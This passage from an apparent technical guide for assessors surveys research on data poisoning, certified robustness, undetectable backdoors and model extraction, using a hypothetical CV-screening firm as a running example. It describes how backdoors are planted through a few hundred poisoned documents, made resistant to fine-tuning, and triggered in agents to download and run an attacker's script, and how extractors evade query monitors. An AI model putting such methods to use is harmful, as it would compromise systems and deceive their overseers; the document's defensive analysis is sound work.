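A smaller ε means that one record matters less, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. If an attacker controls k records instead of one, ε becomes kε and δ is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses this group bound.

Both terms grow exponentially with k, so the guarantee weakens quickly as more records change. Suppose the firm trained its model privately many times, and 90% of the resulting models shortlisted an applicant while 10% rejected them. Ignoring δ, an attacker who changes k records can raise the share that reject to at most 0.1 × e^(kε). "Shortlist" is guaranteed to keep its majority if this bound is below one half, which means k < ln 5/ε, or about 1.6/ε. The guarantee therefore covers 16 changed records at ε = 0.1, one at ε =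 1 and none at ε = 2. Covering 250 would require an ε of about 0.0064, and a model trained with that much noise would probably learn very little from 50,000 CVs.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) distinguishes differential privacy, which as usually applied protects an overall measure such as accuracy, from partition aggregation, which protects each prediction separately. An applicant who challenges a rejection needs a guarantee about that individual prediction. The calculation above provides one only because it takes the majority answer of many trained models.

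*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives a stronger guarantee from the same noise by tracking the smallest possible δ for every value of ε instead of using a single pair. Its experiments take ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and train it further on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The guarantee can also allow for a limited change to the test image on top of a limited amount of poison, so it covers a backdoor attacker who poisons the data and later presents a trigger. However, the trigger must be a small change in pixel values. A CV line naming an obscure certificate has no obvious equivalent to such a change, so the result does not transfer to the screening firm.

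The paper also corrects an earlier certificate by other researchers, which did not account for how the attacker's influence on each training step grows with the number of changed records. An assessor who receives a proof should therefore ask who has checked it and whether the software computes what the theorem describes.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that has been used to pretrain a sizeable language model. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) has 1 billion parameters and was trained with differential privacy from start to finish. At its release, it was the largest such model with public weights. Its developers acknowledge that it is less useful than models trained without privacy. The guarantee bounds what the model can reveal about individual data points. To get a poisoning certificate, an assessor would have to apply the group bound to the model's ε, which gives no meaningful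 guarantee against hundreds of planted documents unless ε is tiny.

### Following the parameters through training

Another approach keeps the ordinary training procedure and calculates how far poison could shift the parameters. Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues (2025) developed it for poisoning in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extended it to related problems, such as removing data, in *Abstract Gradient Training*.

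A neural network learns in steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one (the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error), and moves the parameters by the average. *Abstract Gradient Training* replaces each parameter's value with an interval, say from 0.31 to 0.34, that contains every value the attacker could have caused. At each step it works out the widest possible range of gradients, given the current intervals and up to n poisoned examples, and widens the intervals to match. After the last step the intervals form a box Θ that contains every model the attacker could have produced. In the notation of the definition of a certificate, where M is the training procedure, T(D) the set of datasets the attacker could create and J the damage,

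max J(M(D̃)) over D̃ in T(D) ≤ max J(θ) over θ in Θ.

If every model in the box gives the same output, no attack within the budget can change it.

The box also contains many models that no attacker could produce. The calculation picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to poison the same n examples for all of them. The certificate is still valid, but it overestimates what an attacker can do, and the overestimate grows with every training step. Getting a meaningful result often required large batches or short training runs.

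The interval method gave much looser bounds than an exact calculation on a toy problem with 128 data points, 10 parameters and one flipped label. The interval method took about two seconds and gave intervals with a combined width of 339.7. The exact calculation, which covered the whole training run, took 54 minutes and gave a combined width of 15.3.

The larger case studies used the fast method:

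- For household electricity use, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units kept an informative error bound even when the attacker could alter 10,000 examples, the entire dataset. Each alteration had to be very small, so the number of poisoned examples alone says little about this budget.
- For retinal scans, the researchers pre-trained a small network and then retrained only its final layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from a new disease class. About 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to bring the certified accuracy down to that of the model before retraining.
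- For steering a car, they again pre-trained a network and retrained only its later layers. They bounded the error when an attacker could slightly alter the steering angles attached to some of the images.

Sosnin and colleagues compared this approach with partition aggregation on MNIST with flipped labels. Partition aggregation gave the stronger certificate at every budget tested, but their method took seconds, while they put the time for partition aggregation's 3,000 voting models at about 20 hours. (Levine and Feizi's training times for their label-flipping version add up to about 8 hours, excluding the shared feature training.)

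These guarantees assume that the attacker cannot influence the initial parameters, the order of the examples or settings such as the batch size. The screening firm would have to be careful about the order, because an applicant who sends in one extra CV could shift every later record into a different batch. The proof does not cover that case. Partition aggregation does cover it, because an extra record affects only one part.

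*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* can remove this pessimism. Sosnin and colleagues write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables for which examples the attacker alters, and give it to a commercial solver. Each solution the solver finds is a real attack, and each bound it proves is a valid certificate. The answer is exact when the strongest attack found matches the bound. If time runs out first, the bound is still valid, and the gap between the two is the remaining uncertainty.

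The exact method does not scale well. Each model tested had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only for fewer than six flipped labels. Exactness was still useful, because the faster interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% on the same problems. But for now, the method is more useful to researchers who want to see what an optimal attack looks like than to an assessor.

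### Certificates for generated text

A classifier chooses from a short list of outcomes, whereas a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and each token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition aggregation to text generation by having the models vote on every token and then continue from the winning one.

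An output has *stability* if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. It has *validity* if no attack within the budget can make the model produce a particular harmful output. Stability is often stricter than necessary. If poison changes "You should clean the surface" to "To clean the surface", the output is not stable, but the change is harmless. An assessor usually cares more about validity, such as whether poison could make the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

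The ordinary rule applies to stability, so a token is certain to survive k changes if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. For validity, a new method called *Targeted Partition Aggregation* calculates the fewest changes that would make one chosen token win. Suppose 500 models vote 220 for A, 200 for B and 80 for a harmful token H. The attacker can make B overtake A with 11 changes, so the output is not very stable. To make H win, the attacker has to take votes from A until A is level with B, and then from both. After 87 changes H ties for the lead at 167 votes, and after 88 it wins outright. Causing the harmful output therefore takes about eight times as many changes as causing any change of output.

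Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment was on *tool-calling*, in which a model acts by choosing a piece of software to run. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on each part. In the median test case, an attacker needed at least 249 changes to make the system call a different tool. They describe this as poisoning 0.5% of the dataset, but they count altering an example as two changes, a removal and an addition, so 249 changes means about 249 added examples or 124 altered ones.

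The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, one answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although enough parallel hardware would remove the delay. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Longer outputs are much harder to certify. A second experiment used models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, trained on human preferences between answers, with the preference data split into 20 parts. With 20 models, the voting rule can certify an output against at most nine changes. The ranges below cover the three model sizes.

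| Guarantee | Budget of 1 change | Budget of 9 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: share of answers whose first token cannot change | 86–95% | 10–46% |
| Stability: average certified length | about 6 tokens | half a token or less |
| Stability with a run-off vote: average certified length | about 8 tokens | about 1 token |
| Validity: average length before a known harmful answer can continue | 20–25 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

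The paper's abstract reports certificates for eight tokens of stable text, but the table shows that this figure is for an attacker who can make a single change. A collective certificate keeps the validity figure above 21 tokens even at nine changes, but it assumes the attacker must spread one budget over a whole batch of prompts, so it is the wrong guarantee for someone worried about one particular harmful answer.

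Certificates can also be large for uninteresting reasons. Some later phrases were more robust than earlier ones, which Ghitu and Wicker traced to the models falling back on stock refusals. If five hundred models all say "I can't help with that," that response wins the vote by a wide margin.

Voting also helped against more poison than the proofs cover. With about 10% of the preference data poisoned, the highest measured attack success rate was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the vote. Each voting model had trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, which may explain part of the difference. This result is experimental and covers one attack, so a different attack might succeed more often.

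### What an assessor can do with a certificate

An assessor should first check that the certificate belongs to the system in use. If a firm certifies a vote among 1,000 models but deploys one model trained on all the data, the proof does not cover the deployed model.

A certificate guarantees an unchanged output only if the attacker made no more than a certain number of changes, in this case 160. The proof can't show whether the attacker stayed within that limit. Estimating how many changes an attacker could have made requires knowing who could write to the data. The firm can partly do this with its own records by counting how many came from each agency and checking that the applicants exist. Text collected from the web allows no comparable count, and an attacker who can publish one page can usually publish a thousand. If nobody has audited the data, the report should give the certificate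 as a threshold ("the guarantee ends at 160 added records") and leave open whether an attacker has crossed it.

The base model is a more serious gap. The proof depends on one bad example affecting only one vote. But if the firm fine-tunes 1,000 copies of the same licensed model, a bad example in its pretraining data reaches every copy and could affect all 1,000 votes. A backdoor in the base model could even make the vote unanimous and produce the largest possible certificate. The near-perfect agreement in the tool-calling experiment should be read with this in mind, since all 500 models began as the same model. Ghitu and Wicker claim only that their certificates for preference training cover manipulation of the preference data.

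If the firm licensed base models from several makers and divided the votes among them, a single poisoned page might still reach every model, because the makers collect much of their text from the same public web. Training each model from scratch on its own 50 CVs would restore the proof, but 50 CVs are too few to train a usable model.

Each certificate covers only one input. Certificates for 2,000 ordinary CVs therefore don't show the firm how the system would treat a CV that names the obscure professional certificate used as a trigger, and neither does a good score on an ordinary test set. A guarantee given in advance would have to cover every trigger an applicant might write. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

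The firm can partly avoid this by computing the certificate for each application as it arrives. Suppose an agency has planted 100 CVs that teach the models to favour the obscure qualification. Those CVs can control at most 100 votes, so if they change the decision on a new CV, the winning outcome leads by at most about 200. With a larger lead, it would have won without them. The firm could therefore send every application with a lead below 201 to a recruiter. No attacker with 100 added records could then change an automatic decision, and the firm would not need to know the trigger. However, recruiters would have to read every close case, including the many that are close for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

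## Theoretical limits on finding backdoors and preventing copying

Certificates for the screening firm's own records do not cover the base model, which could still contain a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that, for some models and attackers, no practical examination can show whether it does. Defences against copying also have limits.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier does well on the bank's own test data, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

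Their definition uses three algorithms. *Train* is the honest training procedure. *Backdoor* is the attacker's version, which returns a classifier and a key. *Activate* uses the key to change any input x into a nearby input x′ that the backdoored classifier gives the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a classifier made by *Backdoor* from one made by *Train* noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so a tester can't try every key.

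The result covers every classifier when testers can only send queries. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), and nearly all modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The attacker uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but that anyone can check. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the normal answer otherwise, which covers practically every ordinary input. To find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. Seeing many signed inputs would not help anyone sign a new one.

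An engineer who read the parameters might still notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. Their result for testers with full access covers a much narrower class of models, mainly networks with one hidden layer that use *random Fourier features*. Training draws the hidden layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. The attacker follows this procedure on the client's data but draws the weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these weights from genuinely random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which some modern encryption also relies on.

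The attacker needs to control only the random numbers. A client could choose the data, obtain a proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on it, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this helps only clients who are buying computing power. The screening firm is also buying expertise, so it has no agreed algorithm to check the supplier against.

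"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also shows that further training may not remove a backdoor. An attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. A firm that fine-tuned such a model would notice that the model had learned nothing, so a sensible attacker would protect only the part that checks signatures. In most natural versions of the signature backdoor, gradient descent already leaves that part unchanged.

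The full-access construction also has weaknesses. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious problem with the lattice version in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the attacker's, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no advantage over anyone else who looks for the model's ordinary mistakes.

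### How far the theorems reach

Bogdanov and colleagues fix this weakness for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, meaning that the parameters of honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can tell the models apart only slightly better than by guessing. Someone with the backdoor's key can make a large change to any input while barely changing the output, and so could disguise a very different input as an acceptable one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient attacker can do this without the key.

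The theorem applies only to networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must also neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs must consist of whole numbers within a fixed range. Language models normally have a trained first layer, so the theorem does not cover them.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to those in common use. They planted a backdoor in the parameters of standard, already trained image classifiers and masked it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the result from a clean classifier with similar noise is at least as hard as *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in the range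 the attack uses.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector must accept the clean model with noise added, because it makes the same decisions as the original. But honest suppliers rarely have a reason to add such noise. An assessor who could recognise it might therefore treat unexplained noise as suspicious. The proof does not rule this out, although the assessor would then reject the few models from honest suppliers that contain such noise.

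*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), another May paper on modern networks, gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting. A proof for real models would probably need a mathematical description of how training distributes their parameters, and no such description exists.

For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier construction based on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. The construction is far too slow to use, and even the models without backdoors in the comparison must contain scrambled programs. So none of these theorems shows that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its parameters. This should not reassure the screening firm much, because no theorem shows that such a person can find a backdoor either.

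Searching for backdoors is still worthwhile because the theorems concern an attacker who uses the best available construction, and a careless attacker may leave traces that a standard tool finds. Finding a backdoor is strong evidence that the model is compromised, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that it is clean.

### Installing a backdoor through labels means teaching the trigger rule

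Someone who can only poison training data has less control than a supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker with a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The question is whether the attacker can plant a rule that the model follows but no defender can work out. If so, the attacker could keep producing new triggers even if a defender blocked each one as it appeared.

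Kaneko proves that this is impossible when the rule enters training only through labels. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples (xᵢ, V(xᵢ)), where the label determines whether the example teaches the normal answer or the malicious one. Let Train(S) be the resulting model, and let B(M, x) equal 1 when model M shows the malicious behaviour on input x. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To evaluate h on an input x, someone trains the model on the examples, gives it x and checks whether the backdoor fires. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs, h detects 95% of triggers with a 2% false alarm rate. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a method for learning V from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get an equally good detector for new triggers.

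Conversely, if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because a procedure that succeeded would be an efficient way to learn the rule. A secret key does not help the attacker. A defender with full access can read any key in the input or system instructions, and the same argument applies to a key in the parameters because it got there through the labels.

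Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it fired if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the range of scores across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers; guessing scores 50%.

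| Trigger rule | Attacker, on training examples | Attacker, on new inputs | Defender, on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of the training triggers but learned nothing that worked on new ones, so the attacker had no usable backdoor. The experiment shows that ordinary training cannot learn the hard rule, but some other method might, because lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security.

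### What the defender must already have

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule. It assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. Kaneko suggests getting the triggering inputs from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or from investigating an incident. The theorem does not solve the separate problems of detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger and removing the behaviour.

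Suppose the staffing agency's poisoned CVs teach the model to favour anyone with an obscure professional certificate. Once someone notices several undeserving applicants who all have it, the firm can collect their CVs and train a detector. Before that, it cannot tell which of its 50,000 records to label as triggers.

Defenders can sometimes find examples by searching the model. Kaneko used an existing search tool on backdoors that fired only if the input contained every string in a secret set. With one or two strings, a defender using the tool's suggestions needed no more examples than one who was told the rule. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The tool also had to be given the malicious response to search for, which an assessor usually doesn't know.

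The theorem also fits a dishonest recruiter, who controls labels by recording false decisions, better than it fits the staffing agency. The agency controls only text, so it has to introduce its trigger rule through the CVs. Kaneko extends the result to any dataset that someone could efficiently compute from labelled examples of the rule, which may cover a simple plan such as sending in many strong CVs that all name the certificate. The theorem does not cover text that the attacker has optimised against a secret rule.

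### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without looking for them, and compares it to washing your hands without checking which germs are on them. The defence would work even against an undetectable backdoor, but only for certain tasks.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user draws a random number, say 60, and asks for 37 + 60, which gives 97, and 45 − 60, which gives 85. Then 97 + 85 gives 82, the right answer. The chance that at least one of the three steps fails is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very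 unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

If an attacker has corrupted a model's answer on one particular input, a defender may be able to work out the correct answer from the model's answers elsewhere. When the correct scores are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can pick two random points on a line through that input, query the model at both, and use the two scores to estimate the score at the input. Repeating this and taking the median of the estimates removes the effect of a few corrupted answers. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables, and the defender does not need access to the model's parameters or have to assume that the supplier is honest.

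The accuracy requirement is strict. In the basic version, guaranteeing that the scores on n inputs are within δ of a clean model's scores requires the original model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 20 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 0.1/400 = 0.00025. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version that needs much less accuracy if the noise in the true labels is not malicious, and methods for tasks whose correct answers are close to a polynomial or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

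These are all assumptions about the task, and the defender must also know how the task's inputs are distributed. Whether an applicant deserves an interview is not close to a linear function of the words in a CV, and nobody can pick a random point on a line between two CVs. The method must also take fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch, since a firm that could do that would not need the suspect model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models, but the screening firm can't use it yet.

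### A dishonest supplier and a poisoned dataset

An assessor should say which kind of attacker a backdoor search was meant to catch. Choudhary and colleagues distinguish poisoners, who influence a model indirectly through its data, from suppliers, who can change its parameters or training procedure.

A firm may trust its supplier but worry about strangers who planted web pages in the pretraining data. Those strangers controlled neither the random numbers nor the finished parameters. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* suggests, but does not prove, that backdoors planted through data alone would probably be detectable, because they tend to leave statistical traces in a model's internal representations. Still, more searching, better tools and examples from real incidents could improve the evidence, and the assessor can reasonably ask for them.

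If the supplier might be dishonest, searching better for backdoors may not help. The assessor would need evidence of how the supplier trained the model, or controls that limit the harm a backdoor could do, such as having a recruiter review every automatic shortlisting. Even perfect data records from the supplier would not be enough, because the random-number attack doesn't change the data.

If the firm can reach the base model only through an API, the signature theorem applies whatever the model's design, and no amount of querying can rule out a backdoor. Kaneko's result would not help, because it assumes full access to the model. A report could state the position in one sentence: "We searched the parameters with two named tools, assuming that the supplier trained the model honestly, and found no backdoor." Without the clause about honest training, readers would probably think the finding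 holds even if the supplier was dishonest.

### Recovering a model by solving equations

Extraction is easiest to analyse for a *logistic model*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the screening firm had built one with 20 numerical inputs, such as years of experience and number of relevant qualifications. Its output would be

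p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b)).

The attacker knows the inputs x and sees p. The unknowns are the 20 weights w and the constant b. Rearranging gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b,

which is a linear equation in the unknowns. Every exact answer provides one such equation, so 21 suitable queries provide 21 equations in 21 unknowns, and the attacker can solve them. The queries are suitable if none of the equations follows from the others.

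To keep the arithmetic easy, the attacker first sets every input to zero. If the model returns 0.20, then b = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386. Next the attacker changes years of experience to 1 and leaves the other inputs at zero. If the model returns 0.25, then w₁ + b = ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.099, so w₁ = 0.287. Nineteen more queries give the other weights. The attack works the same way whether the firm trained the model on 50 records or 50,000.

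In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic models with two possible outcomes by querying them. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input tested. They also copied a logistic model that they had trained on Amazon's prediction service, although the service transformed the inputs. Working out the transformation and the weights took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and about 15 cents.

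The screening firm's actual system is a fine-tuned language model, which has far too many parameters for this method to recover in full. But researchers have copied much of the behaviour of such models by training other models on their answers.

### Why useful answers are also training examples

A customer pays for an answer because it reveals what the model would decide about an applicant. The applicant's CV and that answer together make a labelled example, like those the firm used to train its own system. Random answers would be useless to someone trying to copy the model, but also to the customer.

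Learning theory turns this into a limit on how many answers an operator can give. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control over each use, includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. It also shows that an operator who wants to prevent copies with an error of at most ε must keep the number of answers N below

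c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the model, δ is a small probability of failure and c is a constant. If the operator wants to prevent even copies with twice the error, the cap falls to a quarter.

The screening firm could not use this formula to set a safe number of questions. The constant is unspecified and d is very large for a language model, so the cap may be far above the number of questions an extractor needs, especially one that licenses the same base model. A system must stay under the cap to resist extraction, but staying under it doesn't show that the system resists extraction.

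### Defences that only watch the queries

An operator might give clients full answers and block only those whose questions look like an attempt to copy the model. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) analyses defences of this kind. A good one must be *complete*, meaning that honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound*, meaning that it catches extractors before they can copy the model.

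There is a plausible argument that both are possible. Some models are hard to learn from randomly chosen examples but easy to learn from carefully chosen ones. If the defence blocks everyone whose questions don't look like a random sample of ordinary cases, an extractor has to learn from such a sample, which is hard for these models.

Karchmer proved that for an important class of models, those that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence that watches queries and meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound. The proof assumes that even algorithms much slower than those usually considered efficient cannot solve a problem called *learning parity with noise*. The problem is to find a secret set of bit positions from many random bit strings. Each string is labelled according to whether it has an odd or even number of ones in those positions, but some of the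 labels are wrong.

The attack in the proof uses *covert learning*. The client prepares questions that an efficient observer cannot tell from ordinary ones, and uses secret information about how they were made to learn from the answers. The client fixes all the questions in advance, so monitoring how it reacts to each answer doesn't help the defence.

*Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) includes a simple non-quantum example of learning in public while keeping the result private. Suppose a learner wants to find a 20-bit secret, and each public example gives one equation about its bits. The learner stops after 15 independent equations, when 32 possible secrets remain, and uses a few private questions to choose among them. Someone who watched only the public part has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the secret. Karchmer's extractor has no private channel, so it has to hide everything in questions that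 the operator sees.

This theorem shows that an extractor with the right method can escape detection. Monitoring is still useful because many extractors will use cruder methods, but a firm can't cite a monitoring log with no alerts as proof that nobody has copied its system. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem with language models in practice. Extractors need fewer questions as they get better at choosing them, so they may finish before a monitor reacts.

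### Defences that restrict everyone

Karchmer's theorem does not apply to defences that change or limit what honest clients receive, such as rounding. If the firm's logistic model rounds its scores to two decimal places, an answer of 0.27 means that the exact score was between 0.265 and 0.275. The right-hand side of the equation then lies between −1.020 and −0.969, and the extractor has to combine more answers to narrow that range.

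Randomly changing some answers may give only limited protection against model extraction. If the service makes a fresh random choice each time, an extractor can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, in the cases it covers, such changes increase the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor.

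A server can also make every client's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) sets the puzzle's difficulty according to how much information the query reveals. An extractor whose queries looked just like those of honest clients, as in Karchmer's attack, would presumably get puzzles of ordinary difficulty.

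| Defence | Effect on an extractor | Cost to honest users of the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Round the scores | No effect at 4 or 5 decimal places in Tramèr and colleagues' tests; weaker attacks at 2 or 3 | Similar applicants get the same score |
| Return only yes or no | About 50 times as many queries for simple two-outcome models | Recruiters cannot rank applicants or see close cases |
| Change some answers at random | A logarithmic increase in queries in the cases studied | Some applicants get the wrong decision |
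| Require a puzzle | Up to 100 times as much computing for known attacks | Up to twice as much computing |
| Limit queries | A ceiling on the examples each account can collect | Large clients wait or pay for exceptions |
| Check identities | Harder to spread queries over many accounts | Paperwork, delay and less privacy |

An attacker can copy a simple model even when it returns only yes-or-no answers. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 answers on average to recover a two-outcome linear model. With 827 answers, they could train a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of test inputs.

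An operator can also limit the kinds of questions people can ask about a model, though this may suit an outside auditor better than a customer. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), an auditor can ask only how a model treats members of different groups. Finding a small set of such questions that identifies the model exactly is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But in one example, an audit's answers still leak 5.64 bits of information about which of 1,000 possible models is in use, which narrows the candidates to about 20. A proof that exact identification is hard therefore doesn't rule out an approximate copy.

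Query limits and identity checks work best together. If the firm verifies who is behind each account and applies one cap to all of a client's accounts, the client can't collect answers faster by opening more accounts. But a large employer might honestly screen 20,000 applicants in a year. It would then have as many scored CVs as someone who submitted 20,000 CVs to copy the model, and no limit that allowed its normal hiring could prevent that.

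## Experiments that plant poison and try to find it

Most evidence about poisoning large language models, like the one the screening firm licenses, comes from experiments. Researchers plant poison in a training set, train a model on it and measure how often the planted behaviour appears. Some then try to find the poison with methods an auditor might use. Because they know where the poison is, they can count misses and false alarms, which nobody can do in a real system.

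### How many documents a backdoor needs

In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or roughly as much text as 2,000 novels. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set and trained every combination three times. The poison was meant to teach a low-stakes behaviour, in which the model writes normally until it meets a trigger and then produces gibberish.

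The team measured success by the rise in perplexity per token, meaning how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than 20 times smaller.

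The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is closer to the screening firm's situation. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The staffing agency has sent the firm several times that many CVs (400), although clean-label poisoning like the agency's usually takes more examples.

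Nobody has fully explained why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison in larger training sets. Souly and colleagues also found that packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, and they suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate steps that include poison. Another likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model a different response to it. They do have some effect, though, since the attacks' success rates declined when training continued on clean data alone.

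This result doesn't show that 250 documents can poison any model. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a current commercial model, and a more complex behaviour than gibberish might take more examples to learn. The pretraining experiments also stopped before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the team simulated that stage for the language-switching backdoor, its success rate fell almost to zero in one model and below 30% in another. However, the simulated training taught the models to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. A developer who didn't know what the backdoor did could not target it so precisely.

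### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor through all of training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poison. Using only clean data, they then trained each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. This training had three stages: imitating good answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and practising tasks with automatic marking. The attack succeeded if the agent wrote a command that would download and run a script from the attacker's server.

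The team tried two kinds of trigger. An *ordinary* trigger is text that a user's own request might contain, here a certain kind of file path. An *inserted* trigger is a rare string that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The agent had 32 tries at each of about 1,000 test prompts. The table gives averages over three training runs for the more effective of two poison designs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

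| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: success per try | Inserted trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Inserted trigger: success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
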